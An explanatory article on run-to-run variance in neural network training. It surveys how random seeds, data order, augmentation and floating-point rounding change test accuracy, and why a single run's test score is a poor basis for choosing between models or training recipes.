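# Run-to-run variance in neural network training, and why one model's test accuracy is a poor guide for choosing it

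## What a training run is, and how far identical runs differ

Run-to-run variance is the variation in performance among neural networks trained with the same procedure, data and settings but different random numbers. It usually appears as a difference in test accuracy. For example, an image classifier might get 90.1% of the test images right after one run and 90.5% after another. The size of these differences matters to anyone who picks a trained network by its score or reports that a new training method beats an old one.

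A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Most of them are weights, which multiply the numbers passing through the network. An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and produces a score for each category, and its answer is the category with the highest score. A small classifier has a few hundred thousand parameters, and a large one has many millions.

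Training sets a network's weights by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and moving every weight a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the training examples before each step would take too long, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small batch of examples, moves the weights, and repeats with the next batch. One pass through all the training examples is called an epoch.

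Developers split their labelled examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They train the network on the training set by stochastic gradient descent. They use the validation set to make choices such as how large a step to take or when to stop, and the test set to measure the finished network on examples that had no influence on it. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) used 45,000 of the photographs for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, and trained for 200 epochs. With batches of 128 images, that is about 352 updates an epoch and about 70,000 in all.

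### Why training uses random numbers

Columbia University's *COMS4995 NNDL Tutorial* explains that initial weights are random to break the symmetry between neurons. If every weight started at the same value, all the neurons in a layer would compute the same thing, receive the same gradient and remain identical. According to MLAI Bonn's lecture notes *Training Optimization 1*, batches must be selected at random to give an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole training set, meaning one that is right on average. Many developers add further randomness to keep the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Data augmentation flips or crops images at random, and dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each step.

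A computer generates all these random numbers from one starting number, the random seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, and it gives the same network if the hardware is the same and the software is set to behave deterministically. A different seed changes the initial weights, the order of the images and every other random choice. Fixing the seed makes an experiment repeatable, but it does not make a finding robust, as Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023) point out in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, because the result might still depend on that seed.

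A training recipe specifies everything about the training procedure except the seed: the data, the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the settings. A run is one execution of a recipe and produces one trained network.

### Three accuracies and two choices

A recipe and its networks have three different accuracies, which are easy to mistake for one another. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, a study of 25 copies of the language model BERT, give them separate symbols, with s for the seed:

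- L̂(s) is the test-set accuracy of the network from seed s, the share of a finite set of test examples that it gets right.
- L(s) is the true accuracy of that same network, the share it would get right on unlimited new examples from the same source.
- θ is the recipe's average true accuracy, the average of L(s) over all the seeds one might have used.

Suppose a recipe's average true accuracy, θ, is 90.0%. One seed gives a network with a true accuracy of 90.2%, and that network does slightly better on the particular 10,000 test images, scoring 90.4%. The developer sees only the 90.4%. Averaging the test-set accuracies of many runs gives an estimate of θ. Each additional run reduces the part of the error that comes from lucky or unlucky seeds, but not the part that comes from an unusually easy or hard test set, because every network is tested on the same images.

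People use these numbers to choose either a single trained model or a training procedure. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrated the two choices with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells builds one finished classifier into it, so the company wants the classifier with the highest true accuracy. The maker of an e-mail program that learns to filter junk mail ships the learning procedure, which then trains on each user's own mail, so the maker wants the procedure that does best on average. (Dietterich's average also runs over new training sets, whereas θ keeps the data fixed.) Sellam and colleagues make the same distinction between an artifact and the procedure that created it.

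Both choices usually rest on test-set accuracy, and in computer vision it has been common to report that accuracy from a single run. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) considers the choice between networks faced by a practitioner who trains many identically but can deploy only one. Many of these networks may have nearly the same test accuracy and still have learned different functions, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer any one of them.

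### Standard deviation and range

The more one recipe's scores vary between runs, the more a single score can mislead. Suppose five runs score 89.7%, 89.9%, 90.0%, 90.1% and 90.3%. The range, which is the highest score minus the lowest, is 0.6 percentage points. The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean, which is 90.0% here. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.20. Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 0.05, and the square root of that is 0.22 points. This standard deviation across runs is the recipe's spread.

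A sixth run can widen the range but never narrow it, while the standard deviation can rise or fall. If the sixth run scores 90.2%, the range stays at 0.6 and the standard deviation falls very slightly. If it scores 89.4%, the range rises to 0.9 and the standard deviation to 0.32. Each additional run is another chance of an extreme result, so the range tends to grow with more runs, while the standard deviation settles near a fixed value. For scores that follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), the expected range is about 2.3 standard deviations with five runs, 4.5 with 50, 5.0 with 100, 6.1 with 500 and 7.7 with 10,000. A range therefore means little without the number of runs.

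### Ten thousand seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured how much the seed alone can change an image classifier's score. Picard had 1,000 hours on a V100 graphics processor and used half of them to find settings that trained quickly. The main experiment used a nine-layer ResNet, a type of network with shortcut connections that skip over some layers. Training and testing it on CIFAR-10 took 30 seconds, so 10,000 seeds took about 83 hours.

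The mean accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and most seeds scored between 89.5% and 90.5%. The worst seed scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%. That range of 1.82 points is close to eight standard deviations, about what a normal distribution predicts for so many runs.

To check whether the variation came from stopping the thirty-second runs before training had finished, Picard trained 500 seeds for a minute each. After about 25 epochs, accuracy stopped rising and the gap between the best and worst runs stopped narrowing. These longer runs scored between 90.14% and 91.41%, with a spread of 0.20.

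To see whether more data would remove the variation, Picard used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Training from scratch was beyond the budget, so Picard took networks that others had already trained, gave each a new random final layer, trained that layer for one epoch and then fine-tuned the whole network. Across fifty seeds, the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, ranged from 75.25% to 75.69%, with a spread of 0.10. Two networks that had learned their initial weights without labels gave ranges of 0.37 and 0.46 points. Picard thinks these figures understate the variation, since all runs of a given network started from the same weights except in the last layer.

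These gaps between the best and worst seeds of the same recipe mattered because published improvements were often about as large. According to Picard, computer-vision researchers widely considered a half-point gain on ImageNet significant enough to support publication at a selective venue, and the 1.82-point gap on CIFAR-10 was well above the usual threshold.

Not every half-point gain is due to the seed. If scores follow a bell curve with the spread of Picard's longer CIFAR-10 runs, two random runs of one recipe differ by half a point or more about 8% of the time. With the ImageNet spread of 0.10, fewer than one pair in a thousand would differ that much, although about one in six would still differ by at least 0.2 points. The extremes are a problem mainly when someone tries many seeds, deliberately or not, and reports the best result.

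Even so, small published gaps have reversed. Coakley and Gundersen describe how Reimers and Gurevych reran two systems for recognising names in text. The published scores were 90.94% and 91.21% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed names and false alarms. Over many seeds, the system with the lower published score scored higher.

### The same measurement in 2026

Coakley and Gundersen trained 186 combinations of network and data with 100 seeds each, for 18,600 runs in total. The table shows some of their results on images alongside Picard's.

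| Source | Network and data | Runs | Mean accuracy (%) | Spread (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picard | 9-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 1.82 |
| Picard | 9-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| Picard | Pretrained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Coakley and Gundersen | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 91.19 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
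| Coakley and Gundersen | ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 67.94 | 1.41 | 6.58 |
| Coakley and Gundersen | ResNet-101, Oxford Flowers | 100 | 81.00 | 1.78 | 9.02 |

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-20's accuracy has almost the same spread as that of Picard's nine-layer network. Its range is a third smaller, as expected from 100 runs instead of 10,000. The other two data sets are harder. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images as CIFAR-10 but a hundred categories, and Oxford Flowers has only 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. One run of the ResNet-101 on Oxford Flowers could score nine points above another. Part of that gap is measurement noise, since Coakley and Gundersen tested on only 1,020 flower images.

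They also trained the ResNet-20 for different lengths of time. The range in accuracy across 100 seeds was 11.04 points after 10 epochs and 1.54 after 100. It then fluctuated, reaching 1.81 at 125 epochs and 1.18 at 200. Most of the narrowing happens while accuracy is still climbing fast, which fits Picard's results.

The bell curve approximates these image classifiers fairly well but some other networks poorly. Coakley and Gundersen used a standard outlier rule to count the runs that fell unusually far below the rest. They found an average of one such run in a hundred for image classifiers trained from random weights, and nearly three in a hundred for networks that forecast time series, such as road traffic or the temperature of electrical transformers. Two recipes with the same standard deviation can therefore have different risks of a bad run.

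Picard expected the variation to shrink with more accurate recipes, though not to disappear. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (Huang, 2026) partly supports this. Huang trained three architectures on three image data sets, with 50 runs for each pairing. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 averaged 94.68% with a spread of 0.14 points, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, averaged 96.61% with a spread of 0.13. Both spreads were smaller than that of Picard's network. But on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 categories, ConvNeXt-Tiny was the most accurate of the three and had the largest spread in the study, 0.69 points. The average gaps between Huang's architectures ran from 1 to 12 points, so one run of each would usually have ranked them correctly, but it would often not have been enough to rank architectures a few tenths of a point apart.

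## Where the randomness enters, and why every source has a similar effect

Picard's seed controlled several random choices at once, so the results showed how much scores vary but not which choice causes the variation. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied each choice alone and found that each has nearly the same effect, although they report that people most often attribute the variation to the initial weights.

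### What each source changes

All the sources act on the same calculation. At each step, stochastic gradient descent replaces the weights w with

w − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ; w)

where η is the step size (the learning rate), b is the number of images in the batch, xᵢ is one of those images, and ∇ℓ(xᵢ; w) is the gradient of the loss on that image. Each source of randomness changes a different part of this expression.

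Initialisation sets the starting value of w. Developers usually draw each weight from a bell curve centred on zero, with a narrower curve for layers whose neurons have more inputs. Two runs that differ only in initialisation receive the same images in the same order, but their gradients differ from the first step because a gradient depends on the current weights.

Sample order determines which images share a batch. The training software shuffles the training set, either once or before every epoch, and cuts it into batches. A different shuffle gives a different average gradient at each step, even though every image still appears once per epoch.

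Data augmentation alters the images xᵢ. A common method for CIFAR-10 adds four blank pixels to each side of a 32-by-32 image, cuts out a 32-by-32 square at a random position, and randomly flips the result left to right. With 81 possible positions and two orientations, one image can appear in training in 162 versions.

Dropout changes the function ℓ at each step by removing different neurons from the network. Many image classifiers don't use dropout, but it is common in language models.

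Low-level arithmetic can change the number a chip computes even when the formula stays the same. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits, so the chip rounds the result of nearly every operation. This means that adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A graphics chip splits a long sum among many small processors and, to save time, may combine their partial results in whatever order they arrive, so two runs with identical seeds can differ. Summers and Dinneen tested cuDNN, a software library that performs many of these operations on Nvidia chips, and found that the output of one operation differed by 0.003%. Seeds don't control this source of randomness. Developers can switch it off, but this slows computation.

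Even then, results can be hard to repeat exactly. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that results varied with the model of graphics chip and the version of PyTorch, the software they trained with. They studied five tasks and could never make one of them, labelling every pixel in an image, perfectly repeatable.

The last source is the sampling of the training data, from which the images xᵢ are drawn. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs could have been another 50,000 of the same kind. The seed doesn't affect this sampling, and a training recipe as defined earlier includes its data, so a new training set strictly makes a new recipe. This source still matters to people like the maker of Dietterich's e-mail program, whose procedure trains on different mail for each user.

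### Varying one source at a time

To measure one source, Summers and Dinneen gave each source its own seed and fixed all but one. They trained 100 networks, each with a different value of that seed, and calculated the spread. Suppose the three numbers in (1, 1, 1) are the seed for initialisation, the seed for sample order and a switch that makes the arithmetic repeatable. The runs that test initialisation are then (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1) and so on up to (100, 1, 1).

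The network was a 14-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs. Its accuracy was about 90.0%, almost the same as that of Picard's network. The table gives the spread in accuracy and the disagreement, which is the share of test images that two networks classify differently, averaged over all pairs. The last row comes from an experiment described below.

| What differed between runs | Spread (points) | Disagreement (%) |
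|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0.23 | 10.7 |
| Sample order | 0.25 | 10.6 |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7 |
| Low-level arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5 |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7 |
| One initial weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6 |

Each spread is estimated from 100 runs and is uncertain by 0.01 to 0.02 points, so the rows are hard to tell apart. Rounding errors of a few thousandths of a percent gave about as much spread as a new set of initial weights.

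All four sources together give a measured spread of 0.26 points, barely more than sample order alone. If each source contributed independently, the variances (the squares of the spreads) would add, and the combined spread would be √(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²), or about 0.47 points.

Two sources of randomness could give the same spread in accuracy even if one produced much more varied networks. The disagreement column would show this difference, because it compares the networks' answers image by image. Summers and Dinneen also averaged the predictions of pairs of networks, which helps only if the two networks make different mistakes. Averaging raised accuracy by about 1.8 points whichever source had varied.

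A weakness of the method is that the fixed seeds are arbitrary, so the measured effect of initialisation, for instance, might depend on the one shuffle that all 100 runs shared. Testing every combination of seeds would have taken far too many runs, but Summers and Dinneen repeated some of the experiments with other fixed values and reached the same general conclusions.

The pattern also held for a small language model trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Its perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, averaged about 75.5 across runs. The spread was 0.20 when only the initialisation varied, 0.19 when only dropout and similar random operations varied, and 0.18 when both did.

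### A change of one bit

To explain why such different sources have the same effect, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would still give the full spread. They trained the 14-layer network once with everything fixed. Then they trained it again, changing only one randomly chosen weight in the first layer to the next number that the 32-bit format can represent. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313, a difference of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

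After one epoch, the accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 points. The gap was 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 after three, when one network was at 41.27% and the other at 30.85%. It later shrank, and the two finished at 90.12% and 90.0%. Summers and Dinneen then repeated the experiment 100 times, choosing a different weight each time. The spread was 0.21 points and the disagreement 10.6%, nearly as high as when they varied everything.

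A tiny change can grow this way because every part of the network affects the training of the others. The altered weight slightly changes the output of its own layer, and so the input to every later layer. That slightly changes the gradient for nearly all the weights, so after one update nearly all of them differ between the two runs. The next update starts from those differences and adds to them. Summers and Dinneen call this instability, by analogy with unstable numerical methods, which turn small input errors into large output errors.

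Any random choice that affects the weights at all must therefore give at least as much spread as changing a single bit does. This does not explain why a completely new initialisation gives hardly any more. Most likely, once two runs are as far apart as two unrelated runs, more randomness cannot separate them further. This would also explain why the four sources together gave 0.26 points and not 0.47.

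The finding holds for larger networks and data sets. On ImageNet, Summers and Dinneen trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch 20 times in each condition. Varying every source of randomness gave a spread of 0.10 points and a disagreement of 20.7%, and changing one bit gave 0.09 points and 20.6%. Picard's pretrained ResNet-50 also had a spread of 0.10 points, so sharing starting weights across runs may have narrowed the spread less than Picard suspected, although the two networks differ in size and accuracy.

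Changing a single bit has a smaller effect in some simple cases. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that even a small network classifies with 99% accuracy, it produced a spread of 0.035 points, against 0.046 for all the sources together, and a disagreement of 0.30%, against 0.56%. Summers and Dinneen suspect that how unstable training is depends partly on how closely the network fits its training examples.

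Rounding errors also matter outside image classification. Gonzalez-Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain but Useful*, studied FastSurfer, a network that divides brain scans into anatomical regions. They retrained it with software that adds a random error, about the size of the last digit, to each arithmetic operation. They also trained 15 copies with different seeds, which changed the initial weights and dropout but not the order of the data. For each brain region, they measured how well the outlines drawn by different copies overlapped. Regions that varied more under rounding errors also tended to vary more between seeds, with a rank correlation of 0.877, where 1 means identical rankings. The rounding errors caused slightly more variation than the seeds, but they affected every operation throughout training, a much larger disturbance than changing a single bit.

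### Why single-layer models behave differently

A linear classifier has no hidden layers and scores each category with a weighted sum of the pixel values. With the usual classification loss, the loss is convex in the weights, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys. With suitable step sizes, gradient descent reaches the same lowest loss from any starting point.

Summers and Dinneen found that linear models were even more stable than this requires. After they changed one bit, training followed almost exactly the same course. The final models made identical predictions on every test image, so their accuracy did not vary at all, and the spread in loss was only about 10⁻⁷. The convex shape of the loss explains this too. If the step size is not too large, a step on the same batch cannot move two nearby sets of weights further apart, so a tiny initial difference stays tiny.

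In linear models, the spread between runs depends on the size of the random change. Changing one bit produced no spread, a new initialisation produced a spread of 0.03 points, and all the sources together produced 0.10 points. The sources have similar effects only in a network that magnifies small differences.

A single hidden layer was enough to produce the effect. When every neuron in that layer received every pixel, a one-bit change gave a spread of 0.28 points, compared with 0.30 for all the sources together. When the layer was convolutional, so that each neuron received only a small patch of the image, the spreads were 0.14 and 0.22 points.

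With hidden layers, the output depends on products of weights from different layers, and the loss is no longer a single bowl. Suppose a toy network with two weights has output w₁w₂x, and the correct output for x = 1 is 1. The loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero when both weights are 1 and also when both are −1. With a step size of 0.1, each update changes w₁ to w₁ + 0.2w₂(1 − w₁w₂), and w₂ in the same way. If both weights start at the same tiny value, each step multiplies them by about 1.2 while they remain small. Starting from +5 × 10⁻¹⁰, they grow to 0.1 in about 105 steps and come close to 1 some twenty steps later. Starting from −5 × 10⁻¹⁰, they end close to −1, so an initial difference of one billionth in each weight grows to about 2.

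The toy example simplifies in two ways. Its two solutions compute the same function, whereas the real networks disagree on a tenth of the test images. It also starts almost exactly between the two valleys, where a small push matters most. Real networks start elsewhere, and no one has a full theory of why their training is so sensitive.

### Short training and long training

If small differences need time to grow, the sources should differ more in their effects when training is short. Jordan (2023) confirmed this on CIFAR-10 in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, using separate seeds for initialisation, sample order and augmentation and training 4,000 networks for each condition.

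After 4 epochs, varying all three sources gave a spread of 0.45 points, and varying only the initialisation gave 0.38, so each source still made its own contribution. After 64 epochs, the spreads were 0.160 for all three and 0.158 for initialisation alone, a difference too small to be statistically significant even with 4,000 runs. From about 32 epochs on, any one source alone produced the full spread.

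Jordan also repeated the single-weight experiment with a larger change, multiplying one random weight by 1.001 at the start of a short training run. The resulting network disagreed with the unaltered one on 7.0% to 7.5% of images, while two networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on about 8.5%. After 128 epochs, the disagreement rates were 5.14% and 5.19%, respectively. Changing only the first batch of images, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

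Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested a much larger model in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a study of how to train language models when text is scarce. The model had 300 million parameters and went through 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) 16 times. The loss on held-out text had a spread of 0.0082 across five copies with different initial weights and data order, 0.0076 across five that differed only in initial weights, and 0.0072 across five that differed only in data order.

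In these figures too, one source gives nearly as much spread as two. They cannot show which source matters more, because a standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third of its value. Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several copies, and found that varying either source alone gave most of the benefit of averaging, with data order giving slightly more than initialisation.

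### When in training a small change matters

The one-bit experiments made their change at the very start. To find out how sensitivity changes as training goes on, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, used a method they call spawn-and-perturb:

1. Take a network, either newly initialised or already trained on another task, and train it up to a chosen moment.
2. Copy it, and change the weights of the copy by a small random amount.
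3. Train the original and the copy to the end with exactly the same batches, augmentations and other random choices.
4. Measure how different the two finished networks are.

The main measure was the loss barrier. If the finished networks have weights θ and θ′, the mixtures αθ + (1 − α)θ′, with α between 0 and 1, are the networks on the straight line between them. The barrier is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the same weighted average of the two finished networks' losses. If both finished networks have a loss of 0.1 and the worst mixture has a loss of 2.0, the barrier is 1.9, and the two lie in separate valleys of the loss, called basins. If the barrier is zero, they lie in the same basin.

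Kwok and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start of training, a change 0.01% as large as the initial weights led to a large barrier, and so did a change to a single weight. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125 and well before the end of the first epoch, led to a much smaller barrier. After the halfway point, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights produced any barrier.

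The barriers probably don't arise just because the two networks have their neurons in different orders. The neurons in a hidden layer can swap places, together with their weights, without changing the network's outputs, so two runs could end with the same network in a different arrangement and still have a barrier on the line between them. Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm to rearrange one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, and the barriers did not shrink. A better algorithm might find a closer match, but they think this is unlikely because the same algorithm does lower the barriers somewhat between networks with different initial weights.

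Raising the step size more gradually, using larger batches, and using a wider network with fewer layers each made training more stable, but none removed the sensitivity at the start. Altering the initial weights still produced barriers even when they combined the wider network with the more gradual increase in step size. The distance between the two networks' weights grew throughout training, but not exponentially, so the steady multiplication in the two-weight toy example is at most part of the explanation.

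Pretrained networks were generally far more stable than newly initialised ones. For a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, small changes had much less effect than when the same network started from random weights. Fine-tuning from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 was less stable.

More pretraining did not always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned two of the BERT copies from Sellam and colleagues' study, starting from versions saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The version with the most pretraining led to the largest barriers on two of five tasks, which were deciding whether a sentence answers a question and deciding whether one text implies another. OLMo, a language model with about a billion parameters, also became less stable with more pretraining in some cases when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. Kwok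 and colleagues suspect that long pretraining fits a model so closely to its original text that later changes disturb it more easily, but they did not test this.

### An apparent conflict over timing

Kwok and colleagues found that sensitivity dropped within the first 1% of training. Summers and Dinneen had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained networks identically for a number of epochs and then let one source of randomness vary. When the runs were identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, the spread in accuracy was still nearly as high as usual, whereas it should have dropped sharply if the beginning of training were the critical period. The spread fell only gradually as they delayed the randomness further.

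Kwok and colleagues altered the weights once and then kept everything else identical, while Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue for the remaining 450 epochs, so new differences entered at every step. Jordan's results suggest that this difference matters, because altering a single weight later in training led to less disagreement.

This is probably not the whole explanation. Kwok and colleagues describe earlier work by Frankle and others, who copied a network partway through training and then trained the two copies to the end on different random batches. The randomness continued, as it did for Summers and Dinneen, but the barriers disappeared when they copied the network after the first few epochs.

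More importantly, the two groups measured different things. A barrier shows whether two networks lie in the same basin, while the spread shows whether their test scores differ. Networks in the same basin can still classify borderline images differently, which can raise or lower their scores. Kwok and colleagues found that even pairs with no barrier processed the images differently internally. The first steps of training may therefore largely determine which basin a network ends in, while randomness much later still changes which test images it gets right. This is an inference from the two designs, and neither group tested it directly.

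### Studies that rank the sources differently

Bouthillier and colleagues did find a clear ranking of the sources. They trained models for five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, labelling the pixels of photographs, two language tasks with BERT, and predicting which protein fragments bind to certain immune molecules. For each source, they trained 200 times, changing only its seed. They also varied the data by drawing a training set at random from all the available examples, with repeats allowed, and testing on examples left out of it.

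Resampling the data caused the most variance. Initialisation generally caused less than half as much, about the same as sample order. Half the variance is about 70% of the standard deviation, so the difference is smaller than it may sound. The settings chosen by automatic search, such as the step size, caused about as much variance on average as initialisation, across 20 repeats of each of three search methods.

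Each resampling of the data also produced a new test set, and some test sets are easier than others, so the result for data does not show that new training examples change a network more than a new seed does. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, its score on a random set of 10,000 images has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 points, from the choice of images alone. Bouthillier and colleagues found that a formula of this kind accounted well for the variance from resampling. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, the spread from initialisation was 0.23 points, which gives a variance 59% as large as that of a 0.3-point spread. A ratio not far from one half can therefore arise even if new training data has no special effect on the network. The ranking for initialisation is also limited in the two BERT tasks, because every run started from the same pretrained model and a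 new initialisation changed only the final layer.

According to Jordan, two other studies found that initialisation matters more than sample order. Fort and colleagues (2019) found that random sample order affected disagreement less than initialisation did when the step size was below its best value. Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that fixing the initialisation reduced disagreement, while fixing the sample order had no effect. Jordan also cites Bouthillier and colleagues as finding that sample order matters more, but their paper describes the two as about equal.

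The step size may explain part of the conflict. A new initialisation changes every weight from the start, while a new sample order makes only a small difference at first, which training then has to amplify. Kwok and colleagues found that training was more stable when the step size rose more slowly, so with small steps the difference from a new order might never grow to its full size.

One test by Summers and Dinneen counts against this explanation, at least for moderate reductions in step size. They cut their maximum step size to a quarter and kept the 500 epochs. The spread was 0.26 points for initialisation and 0.20 for sample order, but the disagreement was almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.6%. With 2,000 epochs at the same reduced step size, the spreads were 0.22 and 0.24, so neither source consistently produced the larger spread. Initialisation may matter more at still smaller step sizes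 or in shorter training, but at ordinary settings, Summers and Dinneen's experiments and Jordan's give no reason to single it out.

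## How much of the difference is only the test set

The spreads given so far are in accuracy on a finite test set. Jordan estimated how much spread would remain if every network were evaluated on an unlimited test set, which is the variation in true accuracy, L(s). For ordinary image classifiers trained to completion, almost none of the spread remained.

### The main experiment and the split test set

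Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs for each length, and saved every network's predictions on the 10,000 test images.

| Epochs | Spread (points) | Range over 60,000 runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

The networks with random weights and no training (0 epochs) averaged 10% accuracy, the same as guessing, but some reached 14% and others only 6%. After 64 epochs, the mean was 94.42%, and the luckiest networks scored above 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than average.

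To find out whether the high-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000, the odd-numbered and the even-numbered, and scored every network on both. A network with a higher true accuracy should tend to do well on both halves. If a network did well on one half only because it happened to suit those images, its score on the other should be about average.

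The networks' scores on the two halves of the test set were strongly correlated after short training but nearly uncorrelated after 64 epochs. The best quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the single best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

With half as many images, the standard deviation is about √2 times as large, or 0.21 points. The top quarter of a bell curve averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so these networks must have led by about 0.27 points on the half used to select them, compared with 0.02 points on the other half. Nearly all of the larger lead was luck, so retraining many times and keeping the best run would gain almost nothing here.

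### Independent errors

Jordan then tested whether the same lack of connection holds between individual images. Let eᵢ be the error rate of image i, the share of runs that get it wrong. A recipe makes independent errors if getting one image wrong does not change a run's chance of getting any other image wrong. In that case, the covariance between the two errors, each counted as 1 or 0, is zero for every pair of images.

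For example, 36.2% of the 64-epoch networks classified test image 776 correctly, and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. If errors on the two images were independent, 21.97% of the networks (0.362 × 0.607) should classify both correctly. The actual share was 21.83%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Of the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed by more than two percentage points from the share expected under independence.

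With independent errors, counting a network's mistakes is like tossing 10,000 coins, each with its own bias, and counting the heads. A coin that lands heads with probability e has variance e(1 − e). The variances of independent coins add up, and turning the count into a share of n images divides the variance by n²:

variance of test-set accuracy = (1/n²) · Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

An image adds nothing to the sum if every run gets it right or every run gets it wrong. It adds the most, 0.25, if half the runs get it wrong. The spread therefore comes entirely from images that some runs get right and others get wrong.

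For the 64-epoch networks, this formula predicts a spread of 0.145 points, and the measured spread was 0.149. Counted in images, the sum in the formula is about 210 and its square root is 14.5, so a typical network makes 558 errors, give or take 14 or 15.

The images classified differently from run to run are probably those on which the model's top scores are close. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) examined eight copies of a 410-million-parameter language model, each pretrained with a different seed. For each multiple-choice question the model got right, it measured the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong one. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, those with narrower leads tended to vary more between seeds, with a correlation of −0.57. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, the correlation was only −0.08. Nearly all the leads there were narrow,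 because the test's makers chose wrong endings that are hard for models to reject.

### Estimating the genuine variation

The measured spread was slightly larger than independent errors would produce, and the excess gives an estimate of how much the networks' true accuracy varies. If some networks have a higher true accuracy, they make fewer errors on many images at once, so errors on different images are positively correlated and the total variance is larger than it would be if they were independent.

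Jordan proves that the variance in true accuracy equals the average covariance between the errors on two randomly chosen images. The variance of a test score contains n terms that pair an image with itself, which give the coin-tossing formula, and n(n − 1) terms that pair different images. Subtracting the first group and rescaling the rest gives an estimate that is right on average:

genuine variance = n/(n − 1) · [measured variance − (1/n²) · Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)]

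For the 64-epoch networks, the measured variance is 0.149², or 0.0222, and the predicted variance is 0.145², or 0.0210. The difference, 0.0012, is the variance in true accuracy, and it is about a twentieth of the variance in test scores. The corresponding standard deviation is about 0.034 points, or 0.033 in Jordan's calculation from unrounded data. A network one standard deviation better than average would make about one fewer error in every 3,000 new images.

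The result was similar on ImageNet. Across 1,000 runs of an 18-layer ResNet with a mean accuracy of 71.0%, the spread was 0.118 points and the estimated genuine variation was 0.034 points.

Accurately estimating the difference between two nearly equal numbers takes many runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the CIFAR-10 variance measured from 60,000 runs is uncertain by about 0.0001, a tenth of the difference. From 100 runs, it would be uncertain by about 0.003, more than twice the difference. The ImageNet estimate is therefore rough. The true figure could be close to zero or as high as 0.05, which is still less than half the measured spread.

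### Class-wise calibration

Independent errors alone do not explain why the runs differ on so many images. All 60,000 networks could have made the same 558 errors, which would have made the spread zero. Jordan traces the differences to a property that Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in collections of networks trained the same way, in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*.

The property is called class-wise calibration. For a given category, let q be the share of runs that assign an image to it. The recipe is class-wise calibrated if, for every category and every value of q, a share q of the images with that value belong to the category. For example, of the images that 30% of runs classify as cats, 30% should be cats.

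If a calibrated recipe makes errors, its runs must disagree on some images. If all the runs gave the same answer to every image, q would always be 0 or 1, and calibration would require every answer to be right.

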